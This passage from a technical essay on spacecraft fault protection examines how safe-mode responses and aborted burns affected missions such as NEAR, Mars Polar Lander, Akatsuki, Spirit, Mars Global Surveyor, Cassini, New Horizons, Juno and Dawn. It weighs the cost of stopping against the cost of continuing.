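The board's engineers ran 128 simulations on a ground replica that used copies of NEAR's processors and its real flight software. The simulations matched the flight reasonably well for about 47 minutes. Then the simulated craft settled down soon after the first switch to the backup unit, while the real one kept dumping momentum for hours.

When controllers regained contact with NEAR, all three gyroscopes were in a coarse, noisy mode that they enter when the spacecraft rotates faster than about 11 degrees per second. The engineers found nothing else that would trigger this mode, yet no simulation produced such a fast rotation without an added fault. Forcing the simulated gyroscopes into the mode reproduced the repeated dumps, but only with seven to ten times as much noise as the real gyroscopes showed after recovery. With that much noise, the simulated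 spacecraft never settled, whereas NEAR had two quiet periods, of 1.5 and 2.3 hours, between groups of dumps and eventually recovered by itself.

The investigation also found 17 software errors. One caused a wheel at its maximum speed to register as stopped, which restarted a 30-minute thruster warm-up and delayed the first dump. Several could have lengthened the recovery, but none fully explained it. Liquid sloshing in half-full tanks may also have contributed. Data on the recorders would probably have settled much of this, but a protective response had turned the recorders off to save power, which erased them. The board accepted that NEAR needed to save the power, but asked future designers to give recorders permanent memory or turn them off last.

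### Thirteen months late

While NEAR was silent, its team warned that the spacecraft was "highly unlikely" to reach orbit on 10 January unless contact returned by midnight on 21 December, according to NASA JPL's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998). The signal came back at 8 p.m. that day, but the team still had to find out why the engine had stopped and whether it was safe to fire again. They found the cause within two days. On 23 December NEAR flew past Eros and took more than 1,000 images, following a plan the team had prepared in case the burn failed.

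On 3 January 1999 a 24-minute burn put NEAR on course to meet Eros again on 14 February 2000. The craft now had about a third of the fuel it would have had after a successful first burn, which was barely enough for the original mission.

NEAR entered safe mode twice more in 1999. In February a processor restarted for unknown reasons. Controllers had not updated the orbit stored on board, so the craft misjudged the Sun's direction and dropped into its lowest safe mode. This used no fuel because, unlike after the burn, the thrusters were not controlling the craft. In August controllers forgot to activate a new orbit, and the same thing happened. Switching on the accelerometers caused another safe hold in February 2000, shortly before NEAR went into orbit.

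### Mars Polar Lander's stored signal

On 3 December 1999 Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, and its antenna pointed away from Earth as planned. JPL never heard from it again. The two small Deep Space 2 probes that travelled with it also disappeared, and investigators found no probable cause for their loss.

The lander could not send data during its descent because the project had decided to spend money only on things that directly helped it to land, so investigators had to rely on designs, tests and simulations. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists seven plausible causes, including a damaged heat shield and rough ground. The most likely by far, according to the report, is that the software shut down the descent engines too early.

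Shutting down the lander's engines was itself a protective action, because engines that kept firing after touchdown could tip the lander over. The software had to stop them within 50 milliseconds. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor, and a signal from any one of them was enough to stop the engines. This made it unlikely that a real touchdown would be missed, but it also meant that a single false signal could end the mission.

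The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander hung from its parachute. In tests, this movement often made the sensors briefly send a false touchdown signal. Engineers knew about the effect and required the software to ignore touchdown signals until the radar measured a height of 40 metres. However, the written requirement did not mention the false signals, and the programmers did not allow for them.

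According to the JPL Special Review Board, the software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded that the leg had landed after two touchdown readings in a row. In tests, most of the false signals lasted long enough to pass this check. The designers could not have made the check much longer, because the 50-millisecond limit allowed about five readings at most, and the software needed some of that time to stop the engines.

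A longer check would not have fixed the main error either, which was that nothing cleared the marker when the signal ended. At 40 metres the software made a further check for broken sensors. If a sensor's latest two readings both showed a touchdown, the software would treat it as stuck and ignore it. By then the false signal had stopped, so the sensor appeared healthy, and the software would have acted on the stored touchdown by cutting the engines immediately. A permanently stuck sensor would have done less harm, because this check would have excluded it.

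The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Without engines, it would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. For the similar lander NASA was preparing for 2001, engineers added one line of code that clears the marker before the software compares each new pair of readings.

This explanation depends on the lander having got as far as firing its descent engines. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed the loss separately, pointed out that nobody can know whether it did. If it did, the team thought an early shutdown was almost certain.

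Engineers could have predicted when the false signals on NEAR and Mars Polar Lander would occur. NEAR's came when the craft lit its engine, and the lander's came when it unfolded its legs. A designer can program the software to ignore a sensor at such moments, but it will then miss any real fault that happens during them. On NEAR, the software would have ignored the sensor for only a fraction of a second. On the lander, it would have missed nothing, since a touchdown at 1,500 metres is impossible. SOHO's case was harder because its second alarm came from the same gyroscope as the false one three hours earlier, and operators had stopped believing it. Adjusting the limit would not have helped them.

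### Why tests did not find the errors

All three teams had tested or reviewed their protections in some form, but the tests differed from the actual flights in ways that hid the errors.

SOHO's operators checked their modified sequences on a NASA simulator, but it lacked some of the software changes already made on the spacecraft. No independent reviewer checked the commands line by line. Simulations of that week's plan did show problems. When the plan began, engineers were still trying to work out why NASA's and ESA's simulators disagreed, and this work distracted one of the few experts available during the emergency.

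NEAR's team simulated the burn but never simulated an abort. Their most realistic simulator was hard to use and often gave strange results, which discouraged them from running extra cases. When investigators later simulated aborts with the same script, the missing command caused trouble every time. The script the team used in 1997 had included the command, and the board could not establish who had removed it or why. APL had tested the onboard protection before launch, including aborted burns, but the control software had changed since.

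Mars Polar Lander's builder, Lockheed Martin, ran a full test of leg deployment. According to Spaceflight Now, a design error had left the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly, so they produced no signals. The company corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. In early 2000, the sensors on the 2001 lander gave false signals in four of five tests.

After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, more than 50 JPL specialists looked for ways Mars Polar Lander's landing might fail. They identified a premature touchdown signal as one of them. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them, but the software did not behave as described.

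The investigation found another untested fallback on the same lander. Like Voyager 2, the lander had a command-loss timer that was supposed to switch it to a spare receiver. After landing, the software skipped the timer unless a command had been received since touchdown. If the receiver failed during descent, it could never receive that command, so the switch would never happen. The timer also needed 24 hours to run out, but it restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander was never due to stay awake that long.

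Tests missed both errors because the lander always received a command after touchdown, before the simulated failure. A stored sequence would still have switched receivers a few days later, unless the lander had entered safe mode first and cancelled the sequence. The JPL board did not think a receiver failure was a likely cause of the loss.

### What the boards recommended

JPL's board asked the laboratory to reinforce an old rule, "test as you fly, and fly as you test", which means testing the actual software, settings and hardware together in their flight configuration. Normal operation provides some of this testing, but a fallback may run for the first time in an emergency, so engineers have to create the fault deliberately to test it. The board called for tests that inject faults and push software to its limits. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001),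 a lessons-learned entry, adds that engineers should repeat a test after correcting a defect in the test, unless they have a clear reason not to.

The NEAR board wanted every command script for a critical event, including the scripts for handling failures, to be tested on the realistic simulator. It asked APL to review and test numerical limits as carefully as program code, since an incorrect limit had stopped the burn. It also wanted a systems engineer to sign off on critical scripts, a practice NEAR's operators had once followed and then dropped. The board found NEAR's safe modes too complicated because control passed repeatedly between several computers, and it advised future missions to use simpler ones. It did not recommend fixing some of NEAR's design weaknesses because changing them in flight seemed riskier than keeping them.

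The joint board on SOHO recommended that both agencies approve any change to scripts for non-routine operations, and that the team then revalidate the whole script. It also wanted clear rules on who could decide to depart from a procedure during an emergency. With such rules, switching off Gyro B would at least have needed someone else's agreement.

Better testing would probably have prevented all three initial errors, but it might not have predicted everything that followed. Even after months of improvements, the NEAR simulations could not reproduce most of the eight hours in which the craft wasted its fuel. A team that relies on a simulator also has to allow for its differences from the craft.

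### How far cost and schedule were to blame

Pressure was greatest on Mars Polar Lander. NASA wanted it for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997 and was already much cheaper than earlier planetary missions. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many of the key technical areas had only one person each, and JPL's own team had only about ten people. The JPL Special Review Board concluded that there was too little time and staff for the usual checks. It recommended limits on overtime and at least two people on every important task. It also thought some of the project's cheaper methods were sound and warned against rejecting them all.

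SOHO's operators had changed their procedures partly to make the extended mission cheaper and partly to lose less observing time. NASA had cut the job of directing operations from a full-time post to less than a tenth of one person's time, and the post had changed hands five times. The Joint NASA/ESA Investigation Board also criticised managers for putting scientific results ahead of the craft's safety. During the emergency, a key expert broke off to help a scientist whose instrument needed attention. That week's schedule had no spare time, and the team hurried the recovery to get back to the planned work.

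Lack of money is a weaker explanation for NEAR. After launch, the project returned $3.6 million in unspent funds to NASA. Its operations team averaged seven people during the cruise, several fewer than planned, but had grown to 20 by the time of the burn, one short of the plan. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board said understaffing had not contributed directly to the anomaly, but might have done so indirectly by leaving procedures, training and simulation inadequate. It suggested that NASA would have done better to spend the $3.6 million on reducing risk, for example by improving the simulator and building a second one so that two groups didn't have to share.

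## Orbit insertions and Mars missions, 2004–2010: when stopping does the damage

NEAR's aborted burn delayed it by 13 months, but Eros is a small body with weak gravity and NEAR could get back to it. An aborted burn is harder to recover from when a probe is arriving at a planet. The probe has to brake near its closest approach, and if the engine stops too soon, it is still moving too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it. It would then fly past the planet, even if safe mode kept it powered and in contact.

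*Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005), a NASA study, calls a critical event "hard" if failing it has irreversible consequences and "soft" if the team may be able to recover. Hayden and Tumer list seven mishaps, including those of NEAR and Mars Polar Lander. Four of the seven happened as a craft entered or left an orbit. They warn that the sample is too small to represent NASA's missions in general.

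### Pausing a burn instead of abandoning it

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* explains how JPL handles a fault that occurs while a stored sequence of commands is running. Much of the account comes from the requirements Sarah Gavit wrote for the Saturn probe Cassini. If the response to the fault does not interfere with the sequence, both can run at once. If it does, the sequence has to stop. The software cancels an ordinary sequence, but it pauses a critical one and resumes it when the response has finished.

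Pausing lowers *C*, the cost of stopping. In the earlier example, abandoning the burn lost 990 of the mission's 1,000 remaining days. If the craft could instead resume within minutes, and the delay used extra fuel equivalent to 10 days of work, the trigger point would be 1%, provided that the response works.

The pause has to be short, so during a critical event engineers run the spare computer alongside the main one, ready to take over without a reboot. They also disable or loosen some monitors, as the New Horizons team did for its Pluto encounter in 2015. Morgan adds that JPL's responses normally disable themselves after their last step, so that a false alarm cannot keep triggering them indefinitely.

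Preparation matters as much as the software. Hayden and Tumer describe how JPL's operations teams work out what could go wrong in a critical event and write contingency plans for it. The teams then run the sequence on a test bed, with and without faults, and have outsiders review the results. NEAR's team had skipped the runs with faults.

### Cassini's arrival at Saturn

Cassini had to fire its main engine for 96 minutes on 1 July 2004 to enter orbit around Saturn. Radio signals between the spacecraft and Earth took 84 minutes each way, so if the engine had stopped just after ignition, a reply from controllers would have arrived more than an hour after the burn was due to end. By then Cassini would have passed its closest point to the planet.

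According to NASA's *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline*, the team activated the critical sequence eight days before the burn and cut all other activity to a minimum, which left fewer ways for something to go wrong. About a day before the burn, Cassini began recording engineering data on both recorders, so the data would survive the loss of either one. During the burn it sent only a plain radio tone, and Saturn's rings were likely to block even that for two periods of nearly half an hour.

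The schedule allowed the burn to end up to ten minutes late, enough to make up for a weak engine or a short interruption. Later steps, such as closing the cover that protected the engine from ring dust, would have been delayed too.

The consequences of stopping the engine also changed during the burn. Saturn's gravity would capture Cassini 78 minutes after ignition. If the engine had stopped permanently before then, Cassini could not have orbited Saturn as the mission required. A stop in the last 18 minutes would only have left it in a wider orbit than planned. Engineers could in principle have allowed more monitors to stop the engine then, but this would have made the software more complicated.

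Engineers also had a specific reason to expect trouble, because Cassini's main pressure regulator, which controls the helium that pushes propellant into the engine, had malfunctioned after launch. They had considered this failure so unlikely that they had waived the usual protection against it. During the flight, they had to write new responses for pressures that were too high or too low.

The burn went to plan. This says little about how well the restart would have worked, because Cassini never needed it.

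### Akatsuki's failed burn at Venus

The Japanese space agency JAXA had a similar problem with its Venus orbiter Akatsuki, but the fault in the helium supply appeared only during the burn. Akatsuki lit its main engine on 7 December 2010 for what should have been 12 minutes. Venus was between the craft and Earth, so nobody could monitor the burn.

According to JAXA's *「あかつき」の金星周回軌道投入失敗の状況について* (2010), its first report to the panel investigating the failure, the pressure in the fuel tank fell by about a third in the first 152 seconds because a one-way valve in the helium line had almost closed. The oxidiser kept flowing normally, so the mixture contained less and less fuel. This made the engine hotter, partly because some of the fuel normally forms a cooling film along its walls.

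At 152 seconds into the burn, the thrust dropped and Akatsuki began to spin. Lorenz (2015) argues in *Back from the Brink* that part of the ceramic nozzle had broken off, since only a sideways push from the engine could have turned the spacecraft so quickly. When JAXA starved a similar engine of fuel on the ground, its nozzle fractured too.

Akatsuki's software used the errors in its angle and rotation rate to calculate an index of the torque needed to correct them. The limit was 5 newton-metres about two of the craft's axes and 2.5 about the third. If the index stayed above the limit for five seconds, the software would treat the craft as uncontrollable and stop the engine. It did so 158 seconds into the burn, when Akatsuki had turned as much as 42 degrees. A plot in JAXA's *「あかつき」の金星周回軌道投入失敗に係る原因究明と対策について（その２）* (2010) shows the index crossing its limit and staying above it for the required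 time.

This was a true positive, and the five-second filter would have ignored a brief jolt like the one that stopped NEAR's burn. But the craft had completed only about a fifth of its planned braking, so it went into orbit around the Sun.

*AKATSUKI returns to Venus* (Nakamura, Imamura and colleagues, 2016) traces the blockage to a salt that formed inside the valve when fuel and oxidiser vapours met. Engineers had installed the valves as a safeguard to keep these vapours apart, because they can explode, but oxidiser vapour had seeped through the seals. Akatsuki had fired the engine for 13 seconds in June, but JAXA found that this used too little fuel to open the valve, so the test could not have revealed the fault.

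### Would Akatsuki have done better to continue?

Some evidence suggests that the engine could have done more. In the last two seconds before the shutdown, the craft's acceleration was steady at about three quarters of its value just before the break, from which JAXA inferred that the combustion chamber was still holding pressure. The rotation had also begun to slow, from 11 degrees per second to 8. Stopping did not save the engine. When controllers later fired it briefly, it produced only about a tenth of its normal thrust, Lorenz reports, so it may have been capable of more at the moment of the shutdown than at any time afterward.

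However, the remaining thrust was too low to finish the braking on schedule. Even if the engine had sustained that thrust and the craft had pointed the right way throughout, Akatsuki would have had roughly 70% of its planned braking by the scheduled end and needed about five more minutes for the rest. The fuel pressure was also still falling, which would have reduced the thrust and made the engine even hotter. It is also unclear why the rotation slowed. The small thrusters might have been regaining control, but Lorenz suggests that the rest of the nozzle may have broken off at that moment.

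The strongest reason for stopping is that it saved fuel. Akatsuki's small thrusters drew on the same fuel tank as its main engine, and most of the fuel was left after the shutdown. In 2011 controllers dumped the now useless oxidiser to make the craft lighter and used the thrusters to aim for another encounter with Venus. On 7 December 2015, exactly five years after the first attempt, four of the thrusters fired for about 20 minutes and put Akatsuki into orbit.

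Continuing could have failed and used up the fuel that made this possible. Nobody can be sure what the damaged engine would have done, but stopping was probably the better choice.

The delay strained the craft, which was designed for only about two and a half years in space. Its new path also took it closer to the Sun than planned, where sunlight was over a third stronger. The small thrusters could not put it into the orbit originally planned.

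| | Planned orbit | Orbit from late December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height above Venus | About 80,000 km | About 360,000 km |
| Time for one orbit | 30 hours | 10 days 12 hours |
| Share of the orbit from which a camera can see the whole planet | 60% | 96% |

Akatsuki's images from the far end of this orbit show five to six times less detail than planned, according to Nakamura and colleagues. But the craft can watch the whole planet continuously for longer.

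In the trigger rule, *C* turned out to be smaller than one would expect for an orbit insertion. Stopping delayed the mission by five years and lost much of the image detail, but it didn't end the mission. Anyone who had counted a missed insertion as a total loss would have programmed the craft to keep burning unless a fault was almost certain. In this case the engine was broken, and it was unclear how much more braking it could provide.

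### Spirit's loop of resets

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004. On 21 January, its 18th Martian day or "sol", it was parked beside a rock, with no burn to finish, when its signal cut out during a routine session. The team at first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia.

*The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* is an account by Reeves, who led the rovers' software team, and Neilson, who led their fault protection. Spirit stored its data in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Whenever the computer started, a commercial software library built an index in working memory of the files in flash. The index kept an entry for every deleted file, so deleting files freed space in flash but not in working memory. Files left over from the flight to Mars made the problem worse.

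Two incorrect settings turned this shortage into repeated restarts. One let the library take working memory without limit. The other froze any task that tried to allocate memory when none was left, instead of returning an error. A monitor then detected the frozen task and restarted the computer, as its designers had intended. But the restarted computer built the same index, ran out of memory again and froze another task.

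Restarting clears many temporary faults, and Spirit's software also switched between two stored copies of its program in case one was corrupt. Neither measure helped, because both copies had the same flaw and read the same files.

The loop also kept the rover awake. A frozen task held the lock on the file system, and the shutdown routine waited for that lock with no time limit. Spirit should have turned off its computer each afternoon, but the computer stayed on through the night and drained the batteries. Early on sol 21 a separate circuit disconnected the batteries to stop them from running flat, which turned off the electronics until sunlight on the solar panels woke the rover at about nine in the morning.

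### How controllers broke the loop

The software waited before each restart so that people on Earth could intervene. The waits were 15 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, in a repeating pattern. During them Spirit could still receive commands. The team commanded it to send "beeps", short radio tones without data, and the ones that arrived showed that the receiver and part of the software were working. On sol 20 the team received the first useful data, which showed a long series of restarts and unusually low batteries. They commanded Spirit to shut down. Fifty minutes later they commanded a beep, hoping to receive none, but one arrived, which showed that Spirit was still on.

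Spirit had sent no stored data since the trouble began, so the team suspected the flash memory. On the morning of sol 21 they repeatedly sent a command for what they called "crippled mode". The rover's hardware processes this command directly, so it works even when the software does not. The command sets a marker that the software checks as it starts. If the marker is set, the software does not use the flash memory and instead creates a small, empty file system in working memory. That afternoon the team ordered another shutdown, asked for two beeps and heard nothing because Spirit was asleep. Its twin, Opportunity, was due to land within hours.

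The marker disappeared whenever the power went off, so the team had to send the command again each morning. Over the next 11 sols they found the cause, deleted old files and finally erased the flash memory. Normal science resumed on sol 33 of a planned 90-sol mission, about 15 sols after the first reset.

The misjudged term was *s*, the chance that the response works, which was zero for this fault no matter how often the computer restarted. JPL's usual rule that a response should disable itself after its last step would have helped only if that step had been something other than another restart. In April, engineers sent both rovers new software that added such a step by making the computer enter crippled mode by itself after several resets. The software also limited how long the shutdown routine would wait for the file system.

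The new software removed the entries for deleted files, and the team agreed to stop all activities if free memory fell below 800 kilobytes. The engineers did not set a fixed limit on the library's memory, which Reeves and Neilson consider the correct fix. The limit was easy to write, but nobody knew how the rest of the software would behave when the library reached it, and finding out would have taken a long test programme for a rover with a short expected life.

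Data from one rehearsal before Spirit landed showed free memory shrinking steadily, but the software team had more urgent work and did not analyse the data. Crippled mode came from an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder. Reeves and Neilson think Spirit might well have been lost without it.

### Mars Global Surveyor's unsafe safe attitude

Mars Global Surveyor had been in space for ten years, longer than any other Mars mission, when NASA lost contact with it in November 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the loss to a harmless difference between two numbers.

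The orbiter had two redundant control systems, each storing the direction to point the main antenna in an emergency. In September 2005, operators updated the two copies at different times and entered them with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but the team noticed it in a later memory readout and decided to correct it. In June 2006, they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses.

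This mistake removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted an unrelated setting, the emergency antenna direction. The errors had no effect for five months because the orbiter did not need either setting.

On 2 November a routine command moved the panels to control their temperature. Without the limits, one panel drove against its mechanical stop. The fault protection registered a jammed joint, switched to a spare controller and put the orbiter into emergency mode. The craft sent a series of alarms during a scheduled 13-minute contact, but the data also showed the panel moving freely on the spare controller, and nothing suggested immediate danger. The operators called in the engineers they needed, but received no signal at the next contact two hours later.

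The emergency mode had turned the orbiter so that direct sunlight overheated one of its two batteries. The power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery, which would have been reasonable in other circumstances. The second battery could not run the craft alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

Engineers might have noticed the overheating and turned the craft, but the corrupted setting had pointed the main antenna away from Earth. A few hours after the first alarms, radio science equipment at a ground station recorded a signal too faint for the main receivers. The team did not discover the recording until the following week. NASA ended its recovery efforts on 28 January 2007.

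The value of *s* was again much lower than anyone thought. The emergency attitude was already dangerous for a battery before the June mistake. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* explains that the safety response did not check whether the attitude was thermally safe. The mistake then made the emergency mode more likely to start and removed the radio link that people would have needed to correct it. With *s* close to zero, even a panel that really had jammed would not have justified the response. The orbiter would have been better off continuing with a suspect panel until the next contact.

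A common simplification in fault protection made this combination hard to catch. Morgan notes that designers usually assume only one fault occurs at a time, and do not usually require the software to guard against operators' errors. These limits are practical because nobody could test every combination of faults. But a single bad command can damage several settings at once, including ones the fallback depends on.

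The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were not good enough to catch the mistake. NASA had cut staff and budget as it extended the mission, although the board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss. It recommended reviewing unusual changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them, and checking emergency modes for overheating. Another memory readout like the one that revealed the original difference could have exposed the faulty correction in the five months before it mattered.

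### Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's long stay in safe mode

NASA's newer Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, one of the craft that tried to photograph the silent orbiter, began to have computer trouble in 2009. It restarted unexpectedly and entered safe mode in February and again in June. In early August it entered safe mode a third time, after switching to its spare computer. JPL's *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again* (2009) reports that it entered safe mode a fourth time after another restart on 26 August.

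Safe mode kept the orbiter healthy and in contact each time, and after the third event engineers had time to prepare for another. They programmed the orbiter to save engineering data frequently in memory that survives a restart, a kind of memory NEAR's recorders had lacked. After the fourth event, the project manager hoped to resume observations within about a week.

Instead, the team kept the orbiter in safe mode until December. While studying the restarts, engineers had found that further resets could, in rare cases, disable both computers, and they wanted to remove that risk before resuming normal work. Although the software had triggered all four safings, the team chose to prolong the last one. As a result, more than three months of observations were lost from a craft that had already sent back more data than all other Mars missions combined.

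Here engineers deliberately raised their estimate of *L*, the loss from continuing. Another restart had seemed likely to take a few days, but now it might end the mission. If the orbiter had ten more years of work ahead and the repair was sure to work, giving up 100 days was worthwhile as long as the flaw had more than about a 3% chance of ending the mission. With five years left, the threshold would have been between 5% and 6%. Engineers could not have known the true probability, but four safings in seven months gave them good reason to expect more resets. The orbiter was still working well over ten years later.

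The wait made sense only because the safe mode was reliable. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency mode had drained its batteries within about half a day, whereas this orbiter could stay in safe mode for months while people looked for the fault.

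## Lost flybys and late arrivals, 2010–2017: the cost in science

Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter lost more than three months of observations in 2009, but it could photograph most of the same ground later. A spacecraft that flies past its target may have to wait weeks for another chance, or may never get one. Between 2010 and 2016, five missions entered safe mode before or during an encounter. All five survived, and the longest outage lasted about three weeks. The scientific loss ranged from almost nothing to most of a year of close observation.

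### Why timing matters so much

A spacecraft that enters safe mode loses the observations it would have made before it recovered, except any it can make later. This loss is very small during a quiet cruise, but during a flyby, a few hours can account for most of the scientific value.

On 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, NASA's New Horizons probe was about 12 million kilometres from Pluto and travelling at about 14 kilometres per second. A three-day outage that began that day ended with the craft still more than 8 million kilometres away. At its closest, the craft passed about 12,500 kilometres above the surface, where the same camera could show nearly a thousand times finer detail than on 4 July. If the outage had started on 13 July, the mission would have lost these close-range observations.

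A longer recovery also makes a spacecraft that makes repeated flybys more likely to miss one. In late 2010, Cassini had 53 more flybys of Saturn's moon Titan planned over about seven years, or one every 47 days on average. An outage starting at a random moment would have a nearly even chance of covering a flyby if it lasted 22 days, and about a 6% chance if it lasted three.

But safings are more likely around an encounter, because teams load large sets of commands, clear space on recorders and turn on instruments beforehand, and the craft may be entering surroundings that no spacecraft has flown through before. New Horizons and Rosetta both got into trouble because of their encounters, just as Galileo's resets had threatened its flybys of Io.

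### Cassini misses a Titan flyby

On 2 November 2010, Cassini's controllers were loading new software into its spare attitude-control computer when they lost the signal. NASA's weekly log, *Cassini Significant Events 11/03/10* (2010), explains that a flipped bit had corrupted a command, causing an error in the main command computer. That computer reset, and the backup took over. The safing routine turned the spacecraft towards the Sun and switched to a low-gain antenna. An hour later, another response switched back to the main antenna and restored contact.

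The flip happened in an unlucky place. The programme manager, Bob Mitchell, said in JPL's *Status Update* (2010) that almost anywhere else it would only have made the computer reject the command. According to JPL, this was Cassini's second safing in more than six years at Saturn and its sixth since launch in 1997.

Cassini passed Titan on 11 November 2010 at a height of 7,921 kilometres, still pointing at Earth, and took no scientific data. Pitesky (2010) had set out the plan seven months earlier in *Cassini TOST Segment Rev 140 Handoff Package (T73)*. Cassini was supposed to map temperatures in Titan's upper atmosphere, photograph the area where the Huygens probe had landed, make a mosaic of two other regions and measure the magnetic field over the south pole. The instruments would have recorded about 3 gigabits of data.

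Later flybys of Titan could repeat much of the lost observations' work, but they couldn't replace the temperature readings for that date. Those readings would have added to a record of how the atmosphere changed as northern spring advanced. The gap in the record was small, because a season on Titan lasts about seven years.

The recovery took 22 days, although engineers had traced the fault to the flipped bit within a week and expected to have every instrument on by 15 November. Normal operations resumed on 24 November, when the next prepared command sequence was due to start. Waiting for that sequence apparently spared the team from rebuilding the interrupted one. Meanwhile, they kept Cassini on course with a thruster burn on 8 November. Cancelling another burn added only about 3 millimetres per second to later course corrections, according to NASA's *Cassini Significant Events 11/10/10*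 (2010).

When the team reloaded the software, they disabled the data recorder's automatic repair function as a precaution. JPL's *Cassini Back to Normal, Ready for Enceladus* (2010) says engineers still did not know why the bit had flipped. On 30 November, Cassini flew 48 kilometres above the moon Enceladus and made its planned gravity measurements, according to NASA's *Cassini Significant Events 11/24/10* (2010).

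### New Horizons, ten days from Pluto

Controllers lost contact with New Horizons at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time on 4 July 2015 and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*. The main computer had been compressing earlier data for later transmission while writing a large set of new commands to its flash memory, and the two jobs together overloaded the processor. The autopilot switched to the backup computer and put the craft into safe mode.

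The craft entered safe mode because it was not yet in "encounter mode", according to the project manager's account in The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*. In that mode, used for the flyby itself, the software would try to correct a fault and rejoin the observing sequence without waiting for Earth. A radio signal took about four and a half hours each way, so New Horizons would have travelled about 450,000 kilometres between sending a report and receiving a reply.

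The recovery took three days, and the mission lost 30 observations. NASA said the loss affected none of the primary objectives, and the principal investigator, Alan Stern, said it "won't change an A-plus even into an A". Science resumed on 7 July and the flyby went ahead a week later.

The team changed the schedule to avoid a repeat. The project manager told BBC News, for its report *New Horizons*, that they would not write to flash memory again during the encounter, so the two jobs could not run at the same time.

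NASA put the loss at less than 1% of the science the team hoped to collect between 4 and 16 July. Under the trigger rule, safing was therefore worthwhile for any alarm with more than about a 1% chance of being real, assuming an unanswered fault could have lost the whole encounter and safing was almost sure to prevent that. At closest approach the threshold would have been close to 100%, so the team needed different settings for the same craft within ten days.

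### Juno loses a whole pass

NASA's Juno orbits Jupiter on a long ellipse and makes its most valuable observations in the few hours around closest approach. On 18 October 2016, it entered safe mode about 13 hours before one of these passes. NASA said a software performance monitor had triggered a restart of the main computer. The instruments were off as Juno passed Jupiter, so the mission lost all the data planned for that pass.

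Juno left safe mode on 24 October, after six days. But each orbit took 53 days, so the next pass was not until 11 December. On that pass, the team ran seven instruments but kept the eighth, the infrared mapper, off while they updated the spacecraft software that processed its data. This suggests that the mapper's data may have been involved in the restart, but doesn't prove it.

The lost pass had become an observing opportunity less than a week beforehand, when the team postponed a main engine burn because two helium valves had opened slowly. The burn would have shortened Juno's orbit to 14 days. Compared with the original schedule, Juno therefore lost less than the headlines implied. It never moved to the shorter orbit, but it made dozens more passes.

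### Dawn's missing thrust

Most probes coast between their targets, so an outage on the way does little harm. NASA's Dawn, travelling from the giant asteroid Vesta to the dwarf planet Ceres, had an ion engine that pushed so gently it had to run almost continuously. A few days without thrust would change the rest of the route. The team knew the route was especially sensitive to lost thrust during part of 2014, and had arranged short, frequent radio checks to catch any interruption quickly.

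Dawn entered safe mode on 11 September 2014. Rayman (2014), in *Dawn Journal*, a public log by the mission's chief engineer, attributes this to a high-energy particle that disrupted a circuit controlling the engine's xenon valves. The engine ran normally for more than an hour while the pressure slowly fell. The controller then shut the engine down, and the main computer put the spacecraft into safe mode.

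Engineers had needed only hours to recover from an almost identical strike in 2011. This time there was a second fault, probably from the same burst of radiation, and the main antenna began to drift away from Earth at a tenth of the speed of a clock's hour hand. Another monitor detected the drift and triggered a deeper safe mode, which used a weaker antenna. Engineers had to diagnose the problem over a link about a thousand times slower than an old dial-up modem, and wait 53 minutes for the response to each command.

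The Dawn team aimed to restart the engine on Monday 15 September because they had already prepared four weeks of commands starting that day. By Saturday afternoon they still hadn't fixed the pointing problem, so Rayman decided to reboot the main computer. This would put the spacecraft into an even deeper safe mode and lengthen the recovery, but it seemed more likely to work than more small fixes. By noon on Sunday the pointing software was working again. The engine restarted on Monday, using a different thruster and controller, after 95 hours without thrust.

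JPL's *Dawn Operating Normally After Safe Mode Triggered* (2014) announced that Dawn would enter orbit around Ceres in April 2015, about a month late. In a later entry, however, Rayman gave 6 March as the date when Ceres's gravity would capture Dawn, only half a day later than on the previous route. Dawn would not reach its first observing orbit until 23 April, so the announced delay was still roughly right for the science. Drake (2014), in *Cosmic Ray Delays Spacecraft Headed for Dwarf Planet*, explains that the missing thrust left Dawn moving faster relative to Ceres, so it needed longer to spiral down.

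The month's delay is measured against a schedule the team had improved during 2014, when a better thrust plan brought the arrival forward by several weeks. The interruption erased most of that gain, and observations began within a week of the date planned a year earlier. JPL did not drop any of the planned exploration of Ceres.

Dawn's engineers had already removed one needless trigger for safe mode. In January 2008 a particle struck a different part of the electronics chain and caused a safing that proved unnecessary. The team estimated that such strikes might happen often enough to hamper the mission. They decided that a software change would take less work than repeated recoveries, and sent it in July 2008. Rayman (2009) reports in *Dawn Journal* that when a similar strike came in March 2009, the software just stored a short message for the next contact. Like Galileo's patch, this change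 dealt with a fault that engineers understood and knew to be harmless. In 2014, however, the valves had stopped moving, and ignoring the problem would not have restarted the engine.

### Rosetta and the false stars

ESA's Rosetta had been flying alongside Comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko since August 2014. As the comet approached the Sun, it gave off more gas and dust. Rosetta determined its orientation with star trackers, which are cameras that recognise patterns of stars. Sunlit dust could interfere with them, as it had with Voyager 2's.

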